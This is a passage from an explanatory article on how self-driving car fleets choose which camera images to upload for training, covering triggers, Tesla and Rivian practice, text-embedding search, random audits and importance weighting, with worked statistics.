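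The other conditions keep a car from sending the same thing repeatedly. A car might save at most one image every 30 minutes, and only after 20 minutes of driving. It might also keep only the highest-scoring image from one location within 10 minutes, or save images only at dusk, on certain roads or after the driver has switched off automated driving. Even with the 30-minute limit, a million cars that each drive for an hour could send a million images or more per classifier, so the operator also needs a limit for the whole fleet.

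A trigger for a rare scenario produces many false alarms. Suppose 10 in a million images show a car facing backwards on a truck, and a classifier finds 8 of them but also selects 0.1% of all other images. The cars then upload about 1,000 wrong images along with the 8 right ones. Karpathy expects some uploads to be wrong and has people or a more accurate model discard them. The remaining examples can train a better classifier.

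The patent also covers images that the classifier misses. If several cars report a tyre on the same stretch of road, the server can request images of that stretch from every car nearby, regardless of the score from the car's own classifier. Some of these images will show the tyre half hidden or from an unusual angle. They are probably more useful for training than the ones the classifier recognised.

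### What Tesla has disclosed about its triggers

*Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a short article about a talk by Karpathy, describes something Tesla has done, whereas a patent describes only what a company might do. According to the article, engineers noticed a problem with stop signs partly hidden by leaves, in part because the boxes around these signs flickered. They trained a model to detect such signs, sent it to the fleet and received tens of thousands of new examples. Flicker is a sign of uncertainty, so uncertainty helped reveal the problem, but a classifier for that specific scenario collected the training data.

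*Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* (Dynamically Typed, 2021) reports that Tesla was running 221 hand-written triggers in 2021. They covered sensor conflicts and scenarios such as entering or leaving tunnels and cars with objects on the roof. The triggers took four months to develop. Tesla ran each version of a new camera network in shadow mode and compared it with the older network, the radar and the driver. It then corrected the errors the triggers had found, added similar examples to the training data and retrained the network. After seven rounds, the dataset contained a million 10-second videos.

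An audience member asked Karpathy whether Tesla could generate the triggers automatically. He answered that general triggers "will not correctly represent the error modes", according to TechTalks. A person has to realise, for example, that tunnel exits are difficult because the light changes suddenly. An uncertainty trigger is a general trigger, so his answer is an argument against relying on one alone. He gave it in 2021, when networks were much less able to describe a scene or suggest what might be difficult about it.

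The most direct recent account is Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, a talk from October 2025. Elluswamy describes how Tesla reduces 500 years of driving, more than it could ever store, to the recordings it needs. He names three methods:

- explicit triggers
- small neural networks for specific scenarios
- constant comparison of what the model predicted with what happened.

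The list does not include the network's own uncertainty estimate, but Elluswamy ends the list with "and things like those", so Tesla may still use one. In his June 2026 talk, he says only that there are many ways to find interesting data, and skips the details.

Rivian's approach is similar. Its triggers fire on jaywalking pedestrians, drivers who run red lights and large animals on the road, and engineers can send out new triggers between software updates. Fortune (2025) quotes the company's chief executive as saying that the fleet identifies "important and interesting events". However, the triggers use the onboard network's output, so the jaywalking trigger cannot fire if the network misses the pedestrian.

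### Searching with a text description

Text-image search lets engineers look for a new scenario without collecting examples first. A model trained on captioned images turns each image or sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. If a sentence describes an image well, their embeddings point in similar directions. An engineer can type "a car facing backwards on a truck" and get the images whose embeddings are closest to the sentence's.

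In an undated job advertisement, Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, lists embeddings and semantic search (search by meaning) among its techniques for finding rare, surprising and safety-critical scenarios in very large datasets. Wayve doesn't say there how well they work.

On a server, this search can find only what the cars have already uploaded. Searching images still on the cars would require each car to compute and store embeddings. Storing one embedding of 512 two-byte numbers per second takes about 3.7 megabytes per hour of driving. The server could then send the embedding of a new sentence to every car, and each car could upload the images that match best, if it had not deleted them.

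Text search can find confident errors because it does not use the driving network. But a small object may have little effect on the embedding of a whole street scene, and a search for a car facing backwards may return every kind of car transporter. The engineer must also think of the description to search for. Text search therefore suits errors that somebody has already noticed, perhaps in a complaint or a random upload.

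### Random uploads as an audit

Random selection is the only method here that does not depend on someone expecting an error or on a second signal contradicting the network. It finds rare errors slowly. It is mainly useful for measuring how many errors the other triggers miss.

Suppose people check 3,000 images chosen at random from those with low uncertainty scores, and find no errors. This doesn't mean that there are none. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no error in 3,000 images is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

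(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

An error rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 errors in every million images. To get a lower bound, the operator has to check more images:

| Random images checked, with no errors found | 95% upper bound | Errors this allows per million images |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A small audit is enough to reveal common errors but will probably miss rare ones. In the earlier example of a million frames, 0.61% of the frames not uploaded contained an error, so a random sample of 3,000 of them would include about 18 with errors. An error that occurs in only one frame in 100,000 has a 3% chance of appearing in a sample that size.

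The calculation assumes that the images are independent, so they should come from many drives rather than a few long clips. It also assumes that the people checking them recognise every error, which they will not if their labelling instructions are wrong.

A car can choose a random image without knowing in advance how long it will drive. It stores the first image. The second image then has a 1/2 chance of replacing the stored one, the third has a 1/3 chance, and so on. By the end of the day, every image is equally likely to be the one stored.

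### Weighting images by their chance of upload

Random and targeted uploads can be combined into one estimate if the operator knows each image's chance of upload. If image *i* had a probability *q*ᵢ of being uploaded, it counts 1/*q*ᵢ times. An image with a 1% chance represents 100 images, of which the other 99 probably stayed in the cars. The estimated number of errors in all *N* images is then

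estimated errors = Σ *e*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ

The sum runs over the uploaded images, and *e*ᵢ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average because each error is uploaded with probability *q*ᵢ and then counts 1/*q*ᵢ times, so its expected contribution is *q*ᵢ × 1/*q*ᵢ = 1.

Suppose the cars record a million images, and 20,000 of them have high uncertainty scores. The cars upload half of those 20,000 and one in 980 of the rest.

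| | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Images recorded | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Images uploaded | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors found in the uploads | 2,000 | 6 |
| Weight of each upload | 2 | 980 |
| Estimated errors | 4,000 | 5,880 |

Without the weights, the estimated error rate is 18%, with almost no errors among the low scores. With the weights, the estimated rate is about 1%, and more than half of the errors have low scores. But the estimated number of low-score errors is based on only six uploaded errors, and one more would raise it by 980. Its 95% interval is roughly 2,200 to 12,800. Very small upload probabilities therefore make the estimate unreliable.

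The same weights can correct the training data. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2009) describes an algorithm that chooses a probability *q*ᵢ for each new example, requests the label with that probability, and weights each labelled example by 1/*q*ᵢ in training. They prove that if the probability never falls below a fixed minimum, the learner approaches the best classifier available to it given enough data, even when the labels are noisy.

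The correction doesn't always help when training neural networks. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) derives weights that correct the bias from choosing examples from a pool, where each choice changes what remains. The paper found that removing the bias can improve simple models, but the bias can be useful when a large neural network trains on relatively little data, because it partly offsets overfitting. A fleet operator should therefore use the weights to measure errors, and test whether they also help in training.

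No weighting can correct for an image whose upload probability *q*ᵢ is zero, because that image never appears among the uploads. An ordinary uncertainty trigger gives every image below its threshold a probability of zero. Two fleets could therefore send identical uploads even if one had no errors below the threshold and the other had 6,000. Cars that never send data cause the same problem.

If a car selects an image at random but then deletes it under another upload rule, such as a near-duplicate filter or a daily quota, the image's chance of upload is lower than intended. The car should therefore make its random selection first and exempt the selected images from the other rules.

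### Dividing one budget among the triggers

The table shows which triggers are likely to catch which errors. It leaves out classifiers and text search, which can look for most of these errors once somebody has named them. It also leaves out random upload, which can find any sufficiently common error that labellers recognise.

| Error | Uncertainty | Driver's reaction | Later events | Second sensor |
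|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label keeps changing between vehicle and bicycle | Yes | Only if the driver notices a danger | Often | Rarely |
| Pedestrian detected too late | Perhaps | If the car comes too close | Yes | Yes |
| Pedestrian never detected | Rarely | If the car comes too close | No | Yes |
| Wrong but confident prediction for a towed vehicle | No | If the car comes too close | Yes | Rarely |
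| Red light confidently read as green | No | Yes, if the driver is attentive | Perhaps, from other traffic | No |
| Rolling past a stop sign, as many drivers do | No | Rarely | No | No |
| Person pushing a bicycle labelled as a cyclist in training | No | Rarely | Perhaps, from walking speed | No |

Suppose a fleet can upload 10,000 images a day. The operator might divide them as follows:

| Trigger | Images per day |
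|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 4,000 |
| Driver's reactions, later events and sensor conflicts | 2,500 |
| Classifiers for named scenarios | 2,000 |
| Random selection | 1,500 |

These numbers are only an illustration, and the best division depends on which uploads improve the network most. If one image sets off several triggers, the car should send it once and list all of those triggers, so engineers can see which errors each trigger finds on its own.

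Suppose the network makes a confident error about a towed vehicle in one image in 10,000. The random uploads will include about one such error a week. Once labellers notice the pattern, engineers can use text search to find more examples in stored recordings, train a classifier on them and give it 500 of the 2,000 places for named scenarios. When the retrained network handles towed vehicles well in tests, those 500 places can go to the next scenario. The operator should keep the 1,500 random uploads throughout. If a particular kind of error does not appear in them for 30 days, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about 67 per million images.
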